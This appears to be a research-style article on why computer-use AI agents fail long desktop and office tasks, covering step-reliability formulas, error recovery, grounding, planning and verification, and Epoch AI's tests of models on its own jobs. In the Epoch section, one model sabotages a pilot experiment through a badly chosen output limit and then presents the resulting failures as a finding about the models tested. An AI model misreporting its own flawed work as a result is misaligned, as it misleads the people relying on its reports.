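Both of the formula's assumptions are wrong, though it can still fit real scores. In that setting, Opus 4.7 finished 13.9% of the long tasks, which implies about 99.4% reliability per step. The same reliability gives 83% over 30 steps, and XLANG Lab puts the leading agents at 79% to 83% on the original OSWorld. But a formula with one adjustable number can easily match two scores, so the fit is weak evidence for it.

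Many errors don't ruin the task. On OSWorld-Pro, Opus 5 finished three quarters of the tasks, even though 13.5% of its steps made no progress and its attempts averaged 76 steps. If every step without progress had ruined the task, it would have finished about one task in 60,000. GPT-5.6 Sol wasted about a quarter of its keyboard actions and still completed more subgoals than any of the Claude models.

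A small change to the formula allows for recovery. Let e be the chance of an error at each step and c the share of errors that the agent catches and repairs:

P(success) = (1 − e(1 − c))ⁿ

With e = 0.01, this gives:

| Share of errors repaired | 30 steps | 318 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 4% |
| Half | 86% | 20% |
| Nine in ten | 97% | 73% |

Repairing errors matters far more on long tasks than on short ones. This is why XLANG Lab's finding about recovery is important in practice, even though the share of effort an agent spends on repair is a poor measure of its skill.

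Errors aren't independent. Opus 4.8 earned 54.8% of the credit on tasks with about 27 checkpoints. If it had met each checkpoint independently with that probability, it would have met all of them in about one task in ten million. Instead, its successes and failures were each concentrated in certain tasks.

Repeated attempts help less than they would if failures were random. OpenCUA's 72-billion-parameter model completed 45% of OSWorld tasks in an average run. If every attempt at every task had an independent 45% chance of success, three runs would solve 83% of tasks at least once. The actual figure was about 53%.

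Toloka's *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem* distinguishes intermittent failures from "blind spots", tasks that a model consistently fails. In a newer version of the model, 93% to 99% of the blind spots remained. Toloka sells AI training data, so it has an interest in this diagnosis. The rise in OSWorld 2.0 scores since June also shows that new models can make large gains on hard tasks.

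Allowing more steps doesn't necessarily help with such failures. According to Yutori, GPT-5.5 scored 49.5% partial completion on OSWorld 2.0 with a limit of either 300 or 500 steps. Opus 4.7, which took one action per turn in that comparison, rose from 39.8% to 49.1% with the higher limit, apparently because it, unlike GPT-5.5, had been running out of steps.

### Clicks, plans, memory or eyesight?

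Agents that keep failing the same tasks probably lack something specific. Researchers disagree about what that is, partly because they have studied different models and tasks.

In 2025, poor grounding was a good explanation for why agents failed at long tasks. An agent that works through the screen needs the right position for almost every action, so bad clicks can make even a perfect plan fail. GPT-4o completed over four times as many OSWorld tasks when a specialised model handled its clicking. Poor grounding is still a good explanation for models like MiniMax M3, but it explains much less about stronger agents. In the study of 619 failures on long desktop tasks, a click or drag that missed the chosen element was the root cause in 6.0% of cases. Grounding is still a problem for stronger agents when a task involves dragging, exact geometry or moving targets.

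Lu, Weng and colleagues emphasized planning more in BEAP-Agent (January 2026), because they assumed that an agent which starts down a wrong path must be able to backtrack. Backtracking brought only a small gain, though. Planning is also hard to separate from memory, since an agent that forgets a spending limit after 200 turns will choose bad steps however well it plans with the facts it still has.

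UI-Mate's experiment with demonstrations separates the two a little better. A recorded solution supplied most of the plan and doubled the rate of full completion on long office tasks, so knowing the procedure clearly matters. But even with a working procedure in its prompt, the agent left almost two thirds of the tasks incomplete. Planning therefore can't have been the only obstacle.

XLANG Lab attributes failures on long tasks to hidden state and missing verification. It argues that agents perform individual actions well but can't accurately track the whole task. They drop requirements, overlook messages that arrive partway through and submit work without checking it. This explanation has the most direct evidence for long tasks, because the team traced failures through whole attempts. However, the detailed audit covers only three models, and newer ones have overtaken all three.

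A final check helps, but StateAct's check still approved most of the imperfect results it received. If an agent has missed a manager's correction, it will check the purchase order against the old rule and find nothing wrong. A useful check has to reread the requirement in the chat, email or original file.

Misread values were the main problem in the office study by Artificial Analysis. That conclusion holds for short tasks in familiar programs, where the best models made few other mistakes, but it doesn't extend well to long tasks. StateAct could read most data exactly, as text, yet its most common failure was still a wrong value or a misunderstood instruction.

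Steelman Labs, which has a commercial interest in the answer, blames the whole approach of taking a screenshot, reasoning at length and then acting. Rising scores count against that view, but it is plausible for tasks with a moving pop-up. The pop-up keeps moving while the model reasons, so longer reasoning can make the click less accurate. A harness that sent images more often, or let the model act faster, might help more than extra reasoning. Few tasks have this problem, but people handle it easily.

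These answers are compatible if the main obstacle changes as agents improve. Better clicking greatly improved the agents of 2025, and exact access to files still helps weaker models a great deal. For the strongest agents on long office and administrative tasks, the evidence favours XLANG Lab's explanation. For video editing or engineering drawings, visual precision is probably just as important.

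### Failures of judgement at Epoch AI

An agent could control a computer perfectly, remember everything and still do poor work. The research group Epoch AI has tested something close to this with tasks based on its own jobs. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe an October round with six models and 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles.

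*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting an average of 65% of the requirements that Epoch would apply to an employee's work. Like partial completion, this figure calls for caution. Epoch would have rejected the work on every task or sent it back for revision, and the requirements the models met may have been the easier ones.

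We can separate failures of judgement from failures of control by asking whether perfect control would have prevented them. In a pilot experiment, Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Better clicking wouldn't have helped, because Astra had designed the experiment badly and misinterpreted the results. Fable 5.1 successfully made a chart, but its poor choice of what to include left the chart too crowded to communicate anything well, even though it had many examples of Epoch's style to follow.

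None of the failures that Hong and colleagues describe is a failure of control, such as a file that never saved, a figure entered in the wrong cell, or a form that the agent couldn't submit. However, they chose only a few examples to illustrate their results, and they didn't set out to measure how well models operate a screen. Their test is good evidence that control isn't enough for this work, but we can't infer much from it about how often control fails.

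Toloka reports a similar split from a benchmark of 18 models. The models filled in about 93% of functional fields correctly, but only about 77% of fields that required judgement under a policy. In flag and notification fields, 74% of the leading agents' wrong judgements were too mild. The agents lowered a case's priority, failed to escalate it or skipped a notice the policy required.

Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from its test because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch's staff now partly automate chart-making.

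Newer models haven't yet done the same for the remaining tasks. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* lists computer use among the improvements in OpenAI's November models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested Astra, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and four other models on Epoch's tasks. None of the six met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.
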